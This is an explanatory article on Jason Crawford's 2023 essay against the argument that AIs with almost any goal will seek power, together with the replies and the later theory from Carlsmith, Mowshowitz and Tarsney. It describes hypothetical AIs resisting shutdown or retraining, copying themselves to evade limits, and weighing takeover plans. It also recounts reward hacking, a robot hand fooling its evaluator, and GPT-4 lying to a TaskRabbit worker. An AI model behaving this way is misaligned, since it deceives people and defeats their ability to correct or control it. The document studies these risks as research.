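# Jason Crawford's "apple pie" essay on power-seeking AI

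## The argument that almost any goal leads an AI to seek power, 2008 to 2023

Jason Crawford's essay on the risks of artificial intelligence, *If you wish to make an apple pie...*, was published on 5 July 2023. It disputes the claim that a sufficiently capable AI with almost any goal will try to gain resources and power, perhaps to the point of taking control of the world from humans. This claim had become central to the debate over AI. In the full title, adapted from a line by the astronomer Carl Sagan, the baker must first become the universe's dictator, which is what the claim would imply even for a machine that bakes pies.

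Crawford, a former software engineering manager and startup founder, started The Roots of Progress, a nonprofit in the progress studies movement. The movement takes its name from *We need a new science of progress* (2019), an Atlantic article in which economist Tyler Cowen and entrepreneur Patrick Collison called for a field of research into what has raised living standards over the past two centuries and how to speed up progress.

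In early 2023, the question of whether AI would kill everyone was still discussed mostly on LessWrong, an online forum. Within a few months, as Crawford noted in *A plea for solutionism on AI safety*, the New York Times, the BBC and Time were all covering it, and some of the people who were worried wanted to slow, pause or halt AI development. Sceptics could easily reply that an AI only pursues the goals people give it, and that if it misbehaves, people can switch it off and fix the fault. The argument about power-seeking challenges both replies because it implies that even harmless goals are enough to make an AI dangerous, and that the AI would resist being switched off. Crawford therefore treated it as a key part of the case for stopping AI development.

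### From a cup of coffee to resources and power

Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, first set out the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). The philosopher Nick Bostrom reworked it in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) and named it instrumental convergence. He argued that agents with very different final goals will find the same means useful and so tend to pursue them.

*AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of Omohundro's March 2008 presentation of the paper, defines an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal. The argument doesn't depend on what the goal is or how the system is built, since Omohundro expected neural networks and theorem provers to come under the same pressures. Omohundro's example was a robot that plays chess. The same reasoning applies to a robot that fetches coffee, one of Crawford's examples.

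The robot will do its job better with better hardware and software. Omohundro stressed that such improvements help with every later task, so a system able to rewrite itself has a strong reason to do so. He also doubted that engineers could prevent this with a ban. The system would treat the ban as an obstacle to its goal, and might get around it by building a second agent to run the computations it cannot run itself. Bostrom was more cautious about this step, because extra intelligence takes time and computing power, and an agent with reliable expert advice may do well enough without it. He gave the example of the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself there for life and then digests part of its own brain.

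The next subgoal is survival. Crawford quotes the phrase "You can't get the coffee if you're dead." A robot doesn't need to fear death to act on this. It only has to predict that it can't deliver the coffee if it is switched off. Omohundro later put the point in a single sentence about chess, in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016). He reported that a nine-year-old nephew easily explained it to friends, while adults at lectures had stood up red-faced to shout it down. Bostrom limited the argument to goals that extend some way into the future, because surviving longer wouldn't help an agent achieve any others.

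Now suppose the owner decides to reprogram the robot to fetch tea. Judged by its current goal, the change is bad because it means less coffee, so the robot has a reason to prevent it. Bostrom thought preserving goals was more fundamental for software than survival, because a program that can copy itself loses little when one copy disappears, as long as the remaining copies keep the goal. Both writers allowed exceptions. For example, an agent might change its own goals to make a promise credible to others, or drop a part of them that takes up a lot of storage and hardly ever affects a decision.

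The upgrades take computing power, and the defences take materials and energy. Omohundro listed space, time, matter and free energy as resources that help with almost any goal, and added that a system has no prior reason to care whom it hurts in getting them. Bostrom went further, arguing that once the technology for self-replicating space probes exists, one successful launch could eventually bring in the resources of much of the observable universe. Because expanding would then take so little effort, even a marginal benefit would justify it.

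Omohundro called these tendencies drives, and defined a drive as a tendency that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom avoided the word because it suggests an urge. Most people file tax returns because not filing causes trouble that gets in the way of nearly everything else they want, but nobody has a drive to file taxes. Bostrom also held that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal (the "orthogonality thesis"), which leaves an observer with little idea of what a very intelligent machine will ultimately want. He valued instrumental convergence because it lets the observer predict some of the means the machine will use, even without knowing its final goal.

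### Thirty-two paperclips and one button

An obvious objection to the argument is that a machine with a bounded goal, one it can finish, would stop when it was done. Fetching a cup of coffee looks like such a goal, unlike fetching as much coffee as possible. Crawford later singled out two examples meant to show why the machine might not stop.

The first is in a footnote of Bostrom's paper. An AI with the goal of making 32 paperclips makes them, but it cannot be perfectly sure that it has succeeded, because it may have miscounted or a paperclip may fall short of the specification. So it spends some resources on repeated checks. Each check is worth much less than the one before but is still worth something, so the AI keeps checking and acquiring the resources to do so.

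Suppose the agent's utility is 1 if there are 32 good paperclips and 0 otherwise. Its expected utility is then the probability that the job is done. A check that raises this probability from 0.999 to 0.9999 adds 0.0009, and a further check that raises it to 0.99999 adds 0.00009. Both gains are positive, so an agent that ranks its options by this probability alone will always prefer one more check to doing nothing. Now suppose each check also lowers utility by 0.0005. The agent runs the first check, skips the second, and stops. Bostrom recognized this, writing in the footnote that the agent could pursue unlimited resources "if there were no relevant cost to the agent of doing so". Crawford's quotation of the passage omits that condition.

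The other example comes from Arbital, a wiki largely about AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend). Its article *Instrumental convergence* describes an AI whose only goal is to keep a single button pressed for as long as possible. Such an AI would build fortresses around the button and store energy to maintain the fortresses and repair the button. According to the article, an agent will use every joule it can reach if, for each plan πᵢ, there is a plan πⱼ that uses one more joule and has a higher expected utility, E[U | πⱼ] > E[U | πᵢ]. The button goal meets this condition because the AI can always make the button slightly more likely to stay pressed by using up "the mass-energy of one more star". The goal concerns only one small object, but it has no end date, since the button must stay pressed for "as long as possible".

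Each machine gives weight only to its own goal, the paperclips or the button, so even a tiny increase in the probability of achieving that goal outweighs any harm to anything else.

Omohundro gave a partial reason to expect an AI to be like that. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles and waste money without ever being better off. According to a theorem of economics, any agent that does not act as if it were maximizing the expected value of some utility function is open to losses of this sort. Omohundro expected a self-improving AI to look for such weaknesses in itself and remove them. Bostrom thought the pressure to do so was weaker, since an agent loses little by being somewhat inconsistent if it never meets a bookmaker clever enough to exploit it.

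Even if Omohundro was right, consistency doesn't determine what the utility function contains. A robot that counts electricity, its owner's money and trampled flowerbeds as costs can maximize its utility perfectly and still stop at one cup. The Arbital article makes an exception for roughly this type of agent, one that carries a penalty for its impact on the world and has goals it can satisfy in a bounded region with bounded effort. But most possible utility functions lack these features, according to the article, so engineers would have to build them in on purpose, and a failed attempt would return the agent to the default. Crawford's answer was that nobody has an economic reason to build the single-minded kind. Arbital's default refers to all possible agents, while Crawford's refers to the systems that companies would want to pay for.

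### Three claims under one name

People who accept or reject instrumental convergence may have quite different statements in mind:

- Power is useful for most goals.
- Most agents will seek some power.
- Most agents will seek enough power to disempower humanity.

Bostrom's formulation of the thesis says that certain means would raise the chances of success for a wide range of goals, "implying" that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The Arbital article warns against inferring that agents will pursue something because it is useful. A $20,000 plane ticket is useful for getting to San Francisco, but a traveller who can buy one for $400 will not pay $20,000. Predicting that agents will seek power therefore requires showing that no other plan serves most goals better. According to the article, this is a reasonable claim about something as general as acquiring resources, but much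 less so about any specific way of acquiring them. J. Dmitri Gallow doubted even the general version in a June 2023 draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, arguing that an agent with randomly selected desires is no more likely than not to promote its own survival or gather resources, though it will lean towards preserving its desires and keeping its later choices open.

There is a larger gap between seeking some power and seeking enough to be dangerous. A robot that keeps its battery charged is already securing a resource, and nobody would call for a halt to AI development over that. Yet Bostrom concluded that a machine with the goal of calculating digits of pi would in many situations have reason to acquire unlimited resources and eliminate potential threats to itself. His paper's support for this mostly concerns a superintelligence, a machine far beyond human ability, that has no serious rivals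 and can expand with almost no effort. Bostrom said that agents without the technology to expand so easily, or in competition with others of similar strength, may gain too little from expansion to justify the resources it takes. The argument therefore depends heavily on premises about how capable the AI is, what opposition it faces and how easily it can expand, and the story of the coffee robot includes none of them. The philosopher David Thorstad later criticized the argument on the basis of these gaps.

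Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the argument's best-known defenders, state the missing premises openly. *Instrumental Convergence*, a page in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, starts from a superintelligence that already exists and has no single assigned task. Yudkowsky and Soares expect current methods to produce a machine with somewhere between a hundred and ten million strange preferences, some of them so open-ended that no amount of resources would satisfy them. Just as drivers with different destinations all need fuel, they argue, this AI would seek survival, better technology and the material of the stars, whatever its preferences. It would also have to hurry, because humans might build a second superintelligence that it would have to share with. The page keeps the reasoning about small gains in probability. The AI prefers plans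 that are more likely to succeed, so it favours quick plans and plans that leave other agents few decisions.

This version is harder to rebut by appealing to bounded goals, because more resources may always be worth having if even one preference among thousands is open-ended. But it depends on a forecast about what preferences training will give an AI, and reasoning about coffee or paperclips cannot confirm that forecast.

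### Crawford's four levels of safety

On 28 June 2023, a week before the essay, Crawford proposed a scale for such disputes in *Levels of safety for AI and other technologies*. The scale ranks a technology by how careful its users must be for it to be reasonably safe.

| Level | Crawford's definition | Usual access | Examples | What it would mean for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "So dangerous that no one can use it safely" | Generally banned | The most harmful drugs and chemicals; arguably the worst pathogens and weapons | Even the most carefully designed system would take over and kill everyone, so development should stop |
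| 2 | "Safe only if used very carefully" | Trained professionals | Running a power plant, flying an airliner | Reasonably safe to develop, but arguably a few companies should control it and offer access online |
| 3 | "Safe unless used recklessly or maliciously" | Anyone, perhaps with a licence | Driving a car, taking prescription drugs | The biggest risk is a terrorist group or a "mad scientist" |
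| 4 | "So safe that no one can cause serious harm with it" | Anyone, without special measures | Many household technologies | Hard to achieve through AI itself; the world's security systems would have to improve |

Crawford meant the scale to stop people talking past each other. At level 2 or 3, one person can be right that AI is safe, thinking of trained professionals who know the pitfalls, while another is right that it is dangerous, thinking of a malicious user. He called the scale oversimplified. "Safe" here means acceptably safe, which depends on a society's laws and habits as well as on the machine, and accidents may need a different scale from deliberate misuse.

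The argument from power-seeking is one of the main reasons for placing AI at level 1. If sending a robot for coffee risks a takeover, the person who sends it can't make it safe by being careful. Crawford put AI at level 2 to 3.

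## What Crawford argued in July 2023

Crawford's essay addressed only the level 1 view of AI. He himself put AI at level 2 to 3, where a trained professional, and perhaps a prudent layperson, can use it safely. He set aside reckless and malicious users, and warned readers not to take the essay as a denial that such users could do great harm. The case for a halt relies on the level 1 view, because if care is enough to make AI safe, controlling who has access looks like a better remedy.

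Sagan joked in the television series *Cosmos* that anyone who wants to make an apple pie from scratch must first invent the universe, because even the atoms in the apples had to come from somewhere. In Crawford's version, the baker must first rule the universe. He described an AI that deceives people to get money and power, disables its off switch, spreads copies of itself across the internet, attacks possible rivals before they can attack it, and finally sends out probes to gather every resource within reach. He insisted that this was not a caricature, because most of these behaviors came from the papers that introduced the idea.

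### The objections Crawford rejected

Before making his own case, Crawford defended the people he disagreed with. He thought many popular reasons for dismissing the danger were too weak, and he answered four of them.

Crawford answered the claim that AI is "just software" or "just math" by pointing out that an airplane flies very differently from a bird and still flies. Because a program could already hold a conversation, diagnose symptoms and write poetry, he hesitated to name any human action that AI would never perform. He also warned fellow optimists that if they expect AI to transform science and government, they should expect it to be capable of damage too, just as stronger energy sources brought higher productivity along with worse accidents and weapons.

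Crawford argued that a system has a goal if it can act to bring about a particular state of the world, as a thermostat does with the temperature of a room. By this definition software can have goals, though others say it has none and just follows its program. He wrote that ChatGPT in mid-2023 had no goals in this sense. But a system that could set out to cure cancer or raise sales of a headset would be so valuable that he found it hard to imagine nobody would build one.

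A related objection is that AI has no will of its own and pursues only the goals people give it. Crawford answered that bridges have no will either, yet they sometimes collapse, and that stock markets crash even though almost everyone involved wants them not to. He added that every programmer knows that a computer does exactly what it is told, and that this is often not what the programmer wanted.

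The last objection treats AI failures as ordinary bugs, which ordinary testing will catch. Here Crawford cited the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who compares neural networks to ecosystems and financial markets, and doubts that standard engineering ideas such as redundancy are enough to control them. Crawford also pointed to reward hacking, where a system scores well on the measure it was given while missing what its designers wanted. DeepMind had collected cases in 2020:

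- Researchers wanted a robot to put a red block on top of a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. It flipped the red block over.
- An agent in a boat-racing game went in circles, hitting the same targets for points, and never finished the race.
- A simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground.
- A robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object hovered between the object and the camera, so that the human evaluator thought it had succeeded.

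Crawford found the robot hand case the most worrying. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) uses a version of it to show that human judgment does not solve the problem, because a system can learn to look successful to the person judging it.

Crawford compared this to the principal-agent problem, the difficulty of getting someone who acts on your behalf to serve your interests. He expected the problem to get harder as AI surpassed people in speed, knowledge and stamina. But human agents who betray their principals mostly take bribes, pad their bills or fake data, and they don't take over the world, so Crawford wanted separate evidence that AI misbehavior would go that far.

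### The evidence as it stood in 2023

Crawford collected everything he could find that was offered as evidence of power-seeking in AI. He included the sources that Ngo and colleagues cited on the subject and those that Carlsmith (2022) cited in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which also makes a general case for taking the danger seriously. He discussed a theorem, a set of questions for language models, a test of GPT-4 and a game of hide-and-seek.

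The theorem comes from *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019). They describe an agent's situation as a Markov decision process, with a finite set of states, the actions the agent can take, and the probability that each action leads to each state. A reward function gives every state a number, and an optimal policy chooses the actions that collect the most reward over time. Turner and colleagues ask which actions are optimal for most reward functions.

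Suppose an agent can end up in any of ten states, one of which is shutdown, and stays there forever. If the ten rewards are drawn at random from the same distribution, shutdown has the highest reward one time in ten. The other nine times, the best policy avoids shutdown, even though no reward function includes a term for survival. The theorem doesn't require random draws. If any ten different rewards are assigned to the ten states in every possible order, shutdown gets the highest one in a tenth of the orders. Turner and colleagues say that an inequality holds for "most" reward functions when, whatever the starting rewards, at least as many of these orders favor it as reverse it.

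They define the power of a state s as the average, over many reward functions, of how well the agent could do from there:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V\*(s, γ) is the most reward the agent can expect to collect starting from s. R(s) is the reward for already being in s, which the formula subtracts because the agent has no control over it. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, and the fraction in front keeps the total finite as γ approaches 1. If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, the expected value of a single draw. A state where the agent can either stay forever or move to one other state and remain there has a power of 2/3, the expected value of the better of two draws.

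In the video game Pac-Man, for example, if a ghost is just to the player's left, going left ends the game, while other directions leave thousands of possible futures open. Most reward functions therefore favor staying alive, including ones unrelated to the game's score.

Crawford objected only to how much people thought the theorem showed. He read it as saying that an agent heading for a larger part of the state space is more likely to do well on a random reward function, and he thought this added little to the intuition that it is better to have options. His summary overstates the theorem in one respect. He applied it to "any Markov model", but the theorem requires a symmetry in which the larger set of options contains a copy of the smaller one.

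Turner and colleagues also caution that their results "do not mathematically *prove*" that superintelligent AI will seek power. They write that learned policies are rarely optimal and that designers usually try to choose a good reward function rather than a random one. In one of their examples, the action that leads to more power is optimal for only a third of reward functions, because for the others it is a detour. They conjecture, rather than prove, the step from avoiding shutdown to hoarding resources at other agents' expense. Thorstad (2026) criticizes this gap in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*.

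The questions for language models came from Anthropic's *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), in which Perez and colleagues used language models to write tests for other language models. One question asks whether the model would pursue extreme wealth or the greater good if money were no worry. In another, the model is told that its core goal will be replaced by an equally helpful one, and it can agree or object. According to Ngo and colleagues, larger models and models with more training on human feedback expressed a stronger desire to acquire resources and keep their goals.

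Crawford argued that a model that learned from human writing will naturally express human preferences for money and survival, and that such answers don't show it would secretly plan to get either while doing another job. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, discounts the answers for the same reason. Imitation explains why a model might give these answers, but it is less clear that it explains why more training on human feedback made them more common, a finding Crawford doesn't mention. Hadshar raises the possibility that reward hacking was the cause, with models learning to write whatever earned good ratings.

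Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI gave early versions to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies AI risk. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), ARC connected the model to a program that let it run code, reason step by step and delegate work to copies of itself. ARC tested whether this program, running on a cloud server with a little money, could earn more, set up more copies and make itself more robust. The tasks included a phishing attack on a particular person, installing a language model on a new server and hiding traces of its activity. ARC found the model "ineffective" at replicating on its own.

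In the best-known episode, GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, to get help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 made up a vision impairment. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) pointed out that the researchers had supplied the TaskRabbit login and suggested hiring someone.

Crawford left this episode out and noted only that the model had failed. The failure is weak evidence for or against instrumental convergence, because ARC tested what GPT-4 could do, not what it was inclined to do when given a harmless goal. ARC also could not fine-tune the model and did not have access to the final version, which had improved in some of the areas that limited earlier versions.

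The hide-and-seek agents look more like power-seekers. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, put one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated space with boxes, ramps and walls. Each hider earned 1 point when all the hiders were out of sight and lost 1 when a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers' points were the reverse. No agent earned points for touching an object. Before each search, the hiders had time to prepare while the seekers could not move.

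After about 25 million games, the hiders were building forts out of boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to climb in with ramps, and after 10 million more, the hiders learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them in place. After 380 million games in total, the seekers had learned to ride on top of a box to the fort. The hiders responded by locking every box before they built.

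Carlsmith counted the boxes and ramps as resources and saw the agents' efforts to control them as evidence of a power-seeking risk. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a 2025 survey, still uses the case this way.

Crawford called this weak evidence, if it was evidence at all. The agents were competing and had useful tools available, so they learned to use the tools and to keep them from their opponents. That doesn't show that an AI sent for coffee would try to acquire all the world's resources. The hiders also left the ramps alone until the seekers had learned to climb them. Crawford admitted that a more intelligent agent might plan many steps ahead, so the delay isn't strong evidence against power-seeking either.

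Crawford concluded that there was "neither a strong theoretical nor empirical basis for power-seeking", in contrast to the dozens of known cases of reward hacking. Three months later, Hadshar agreed about the empirical basis, having found no convincing case of an AI system seeking power in the real world. But Hadshar called the theoretical case "relatively strong" for systems that are capable and goal-directed enough, partly because of two theorems that Crawford's review doesn't mention. One, from 2022, extends Turner's result to some suboptimal policies, and the other, from April 2023, covers agents that learn a goal in training. The theorems help with the problem that real systems are never optimal, but they don't address Crawford's complaint that the mathematics mostly restates the value of having options.

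Hadshar also interviewed six researchers who work on existential risk from AI. Several said that experiments made up only a small part of their reasons for concern. One of them, Victoria Krakovna, guessed that her concern rested about 60% on theory and 40% on examples. Poor experimental evidence was therefore unlikely to settle the matter for such people, and Crawford went on to the theoretical reasoning.

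### Why a sensible machine would stop

Crawford accepted that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it is dead, but denied that every plan for fetching coffee must therefore include security measures. He could see only extreme optimization pressure making a harmless goal dangerous, by pushing a system to raise its score on the goal no matter what else is lost. Bostrom's paperclip maker and Arbital's button presser are both under such pressure. Crawford wrote that nobody needs the extra certainty these systems pursue, and nobody would profit from building them. Spending the energy of a star to protect a button would bring a terrible return on investment. Even a real paperclip factory is run for profit, and would not flood the market.

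As a made-up example, suppose a batch of paperclips is worth $100 if it is correct and nothing if it isn't, and there is a 1% chance of an error. Each check costs $0.05 and cuts the remaining chance of error by 90%.

| Checks | Remaining chance of error | Gain from the latest check | Expected value after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | none | $99.00 |
| 1 | 0.1% | $0.90 | $99.85 |
| 2 | 0.01% | $0.09 | $99.89 |
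| 3 | 0.001% | $0.009 | $99.849 |

The third check would cost more than it gains, so the agent stops after two. If checks are free, every one is worth doing and the agent never stops. High stakes alone don't have this effect, since the agent would stop after eight checks even if the batch were worth $100 million.

The agent stops only because the $0.05 counts in its own objective. Crawford expected companies to build systems that "understand concepts such as ROI", but a machine could understand that a fortress wastes its owner's money and still build it if its objective included only the button. Crawford's argument is therefore about what companies will want to build, and it works only if they can build what they want. Several replies to the essay concern this condition.

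Crawford knew that Arbital had already discussed asking an AI not to optimize so hard, an approach known as mild optimization. Arbital warned that a mild optimizer might build a second AI that optimizes without limit. Crawford compared this to the sorcerer's apprentice, who never wanted to flood the room but was lazy and had a magical servant fetch water. He dismissed the worry as "piling speculation on top of speculation".

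### The draft and the final text

Before publishing the essay, Crawford posted a draft for feedback. He presented it as a case against being too concerned about power-seeking AI in general, while in the final text he opposes only the extreme view. The draft didn't mention the safety levels, Carlsmith's report or the hide-and-seek agents. When the writer Zvi Mowshowitz commented on it, Crawford replied that a useful discussion had to be clear about which level of safety it concerned. In the published essay, he states the level before making his case.

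Both versions conclude that power-seeking AI was so far only a thought experiment, but that it could suggest research topics and test cases and keep people alert. Crawford allowed that power-seeking could appear in larger models, but he thought it far from certain to arise in any significant system, let alone in every sufficiently advanced one.

The draft ended with six recommendations:

- Avoid extreme optimization pressure and unbounded goals, and limit the resources that any task can use.
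- Expect smarter systems to show more human moral flaws, such as gaming the system and deceiving others for advantage.
- Train AI to follow moral and legal rules, knowing that some systems will learn only not to get caught.
- Subject any AI with power or authority to the checks and balances that a person in the same position would face, including audits and the law.
- Never give too much power to any one AI.
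- Use AI to help with the oversight, so that more intelligence goes into enforcing the rules than into breaking them.

In the final text, Crawford kept only the advice about optimization pressure and unbounded goals and the warning about moral flaws. The advice follows from his diagnosis, since a system under no extreme pressure should have no reason to seize power. The four recommendations he cut would have been useful even if the diagnosis were wrong, because audits and limits on authority don't depend on knowing why a system misbehaves.

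## Replies and later theory, 2023 to 2026

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, objected in comments under Crawford's draft for The Roots of Progress. He took the passage on optimization pressure to be Crawford's real objection. On this reading, Crawford accepted that an AI told to calculate as many digits of pi as possible would take over the world if it were able to and had no safeguards, and claimed only that practical considerations and countermeasures would prevent this.

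### Mowshowitz on costs and competition

Mowshowitz agreed that counting costs would stop the machine from endlessly checking its paperclips, but only if someone put a cost into its objective. Without one, the machine is like a student who checks their college admission test answers a sixth time because there is time left and only the score matters. It might also make 32,000 paperclips to raise the chance that 32 of them are good.

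Counting costs may not be enough either, if the AI is allowed to make money and its earnings count in its favor. If every $10 it invests brings back $11, weighing costs against returns gives it a reason to keep investing as long as such deals are available. Crawford wanted systems that understand return on investment, but an agent can also pursue returns without limit. Mowshowitz hoped designers would make the penalties asymmetrical, so that an AI loses points for spending but gains none for earning. Such an AI has no reason to build a fortune for its own sake. He thought such fixes could work in any given case, but expected them to fail more often as systems became more capable, because a more capable system finds more ways around them and gains more from each.

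Mowshowitz also doubted that people would choose modest goals. They already ask AI to maximize clicks or profit. Crawford's own example of a realistic machine, a paperclip factory run for profit, has a goal of this kind unless its owner adds limits. Mowshowitz also expected that if some systems seek power, those that don't would "quickly become irrelevant". For example, an assistant can't continue to avoid seeking power if a rival is willing to destroy it to make sure of fetching coffee for the rival's own boss.

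Crawford answered that he was making a narrower claim, that a prudent professional can use AI safely. He expected Mowshowitz to agree that a very cautious expert probably wouldn't cause a takeover and that a reckless fool might. For the cases in between, he thought problematic power-seeking was possible, but he didn't expect it. He suspected they disagreed about the basic nature of these agents, but he accidentally posted the comment before working out how to explain the disagreement.

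Mowshowitz called the mere possibility of safe use "highly insufficient". He argued that people would also have to know how to use such systems safely, accept what could be a very large loss of performance, and make sure that nobody else used them unsafely, for as long as the systems existed. This weakens the remedy that goes with Crawford's claim about the careful professional, which is to control access, because controls work only if they apply to everyone who could build a competing system. It doesn't refute the claim itself, since a machine can be safe when used carefully even if careful users lose the market to others.

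Mowshowitz rejected the narrower claim as well. He wrote that if developers scaled up the methods of 2023 to artificial general intelligence, even the most cautious user would fail. He listed things Crawford might be relying on, such as common sense, risk aversion and human-like habits. He gave each some chance of working, but expected another problem to follow.

### The lazy machine and its copy

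Crawford also posted the finished essay on LessWrong, where one commenter pointed out that "optimization pressure" can mean two things. People can apply it to an AI by pushing it hard to raise a score, which Crawford advised against. But an AI can also apply it to the world to get something it wants. It might want another decimal place of certainty that nobody asked for, because nobody knows how to shape an AI's motives with "surgical precision". The commenter wasn't reassured by how absurd such a wish looks, since someone who has eaten 40,000 meals still wants the next one.

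The commenter agreed that no company has an economic reason to build an AI that kills everyone, but argued that companies have a reason to build one that cares about future outcomes and finds inventive ways to bring them about. An AI would need both traits to found a business or run a research program. Many desires about the future are easier to satisfy with more power. A desire to follow human norms, or to use only methods that a supervisor would approve, could prevent the problem, but the commenter knew of no solid technical plan for instilling one. Crawford's economic argument is weak on this point because it depends on companies being able to build the systems they want.

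Crawford had dismissed the idea that a mild optimizer might build a second, unlimited AI as speculation on top of speculation. The commenter tried to make it sound ordinary, using the example of an AI that wants exactly 32 paperclips in a bin and is also lazy, finding every thought and action slightly unpleasant. This AI won't build a fortress around the bin, because that is too much work, but it could rent a server, copy its own code onto it and disable the part that makes it lazy. The commenter compared this to a person in debt who takes a stimulant to hold down a desk job.

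Whether the reply works depends on whose effort the AI counts. Suppose the AI's score is the probability that the paperclips are in place, now 0.99, minus a penalty for effort. Building a fortress would raise the probability by 0.0099, to 0.9999, but would add a penalty of 0.05, so the AI doesn't build it. Making the copy adds a penalty of only 0.001. If the copy then builds the fortress and the original counts only its own effort, the original's score rises by 0.0089. If the original counts the effort of building the fortress no matter who builds it, its score falls by 0.0411, so it has no reason to make the copy.

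The reply therefore works for a machine that dislikes its own effort. It is much weaker for the machine Crawford described, which would count wasting its owner's money as a cost whether it or its copy did the spending. Designers would still have to get the machine to count such costs and to predict what the copy would do.

Another LessWrong commenter objected to Crawford's statement that power-seeking had no strong theoretical basis, arguing that more resources help agents achieve their goals more reliably and that people visibly seek money and allies for that reason. The commenter compared demanding a theorem to saying that nobody had good grounds to expect objects to fall before physicists had a mathematical theory of gravity. The comparison supports the claim that power is useful, which Crawford didn't deny. It gives much less support to the claim that an AI will seek enough power to disempower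 humanity, because most people who want money don't try to take over a country.

A more practical suggestion was to instruct the AI to avoid surprising its user, and to warn the user before doing anything that would greatly increase its own influence. Someone replied that the AI would need to understand a good deal about people before it could follow this instruction, and by then it might already have goals that lead it to resist. The person who suggested the instruction answered that language models already had some grasp of what would surprise people.

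The commenter with the lazy machine later accepted that Crawford was writing only about whether a careful user could avoid building a power-seeking AI. But this commenter still expected human extinction even if technical progress brought AI to level 2 or 3 on Crawford's scale, because somebody else could build the dangerous kind. Another participant thought this disagreement with Crawford mattered more than any of the original objections.

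### What a takeover has to beat

In July 2024, Carlsmith, whose earlier report Crawford had reviewed, published *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*. It analyzes when an attempt to take over the world would be rational by the AI's own standards. The AI must be able to make plans, act on them consistently and consider takeover among them. It must also care about some outcome far enough in the future for power to be useful. For example, a takeover wouldn't help an AI deliver coffee in five minutes if the takeover itself would take longer.

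Even then, the AI has to prefer its favorite takeover plan to its "best benign alternative", the best thing it could do without taking over. If the AI reasons roughly in terms of expected value, it will attempt a takeover when

p × S + (1 − p) × F > B

Here p is the chance of success, B is the value the AI places on the benign alternative, and F is the value it places on a failed attempt. S is the value it places on success, minus how much it dislikes what it does along the way, such as lying or killing. Carlsmith calls these dislikes inhibitions.

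An AI that wants one paperclip might be 99.9% sure that it has made one. Ruling the world would raise this to 99.999%, but a failed takeover would end with the paperclip destroyed. The benign alternative is then worth B = 0.999, a successful takeover S = 0.99999 and a failed one F = 0, so a takeover is worth trying only if its chance of success is better than 99.9%. An AI with an open-ended goal might value the benign alternative at only 0.01 and success at 1, with failure still at 0, in which case a chance of just over 1% is enough.

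Carlsmith argued that the classic case for AI risk avoids most of these calculations by assuming that the AI can take over very easily, with near-certain success and by many different routes. The risk of failure then hardly counts against trying, and an AI with an inhibition against one route can take another. For example, it might have a rule against killing but none against designing a second system that kills. Without this assumption, a small advantage is no longer enough to justify a takeover. Carlsmith imagined someone who wants to spend the week with family and also wants one paperclip. Taking over the world to guarantee the paperclip would mean a month away from home, so accepting a little uncertainty about the paperclip is easily the better choice.

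The framework also shows that Crawford's argument depends on takeover requiring a lot of resources. Fortresses and stars are a bad investment because they take so much to acquire. If takeover required almost nothing, an AI that weighed the resources it spent against the return could favor it, unless it also counted the harm to everyone else against it.

Readers disagreed about how attractive the benign alternative would be. One thought it would be worth close to nothing to a misaligned AI, because they expected almost no overlap between human and AI values. Matthew Barnett had argued in January 2024, in a passage quoted under Carlsmith's post, that an AI could get very rich by trading within the law and buy a great many paperclips without the costs and risks of a war. Another reader imagined AIs harming people without breaking the law, by getting politicians to legalize heat pollution and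 then covering the ocean floor with factories until the seas boil.

In a footnote, Carlsmith lists "Crawford (2023)" among earlier criticisms of discussions of instrumental convergence on similar grounds. This is presumably the apple pie essay, which discusses Carlsmith's report. In the comments, Carlsmith also acknowledged that the treatment of instrumental convergence was one of the weakest parts of that report. Carlsmith had considered costs and benefits in the report, noting, for instance, that few people devote themselves to starting a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar check. A critic who had said the report ignored costs and benefits withdrew the charge.

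Carlsmith no longer saw a clean argument that AIs unable to take over easily would seek power in harmful ways. He saw "mostly a catalogue of challenges" that become more worrying as takeover becomes easier. This was a concession to critics like Crawford about systems of limited power. Carlsmith still thought something close to the classic argument applied to systems that could take over easily.

### Power as a set of choices

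The philosopher Christian Tarsney reached a compatible result mathematically in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). Turner and colleagues had considered agents that collect rewards as they move between states. Tarsney's agents make a series of choices, interrupted by chance events, and care only about the final outcome. An agent in a given position can choose among a set of lotteries, each assigning a probability to every outcome. Tarsney defines having more power as having a wider set of lotteries to choose from.

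Tarsney assumes that nobody knows what the agent wants, so its goals could favor any outcome as easily as any other. If one position offers every lottery that another does and more, the agent is more likely than not to choose it. If the wider set of lotteries extends past the narrower one in every direction, the agent will almost certainly choose the position that offers it, and may accept some risk to get there. Survival is a good example of a position with more options, because an agent that survives can usually still get the result of its own absence by doing nothing, whereas a destroyed agent can't get any other result.

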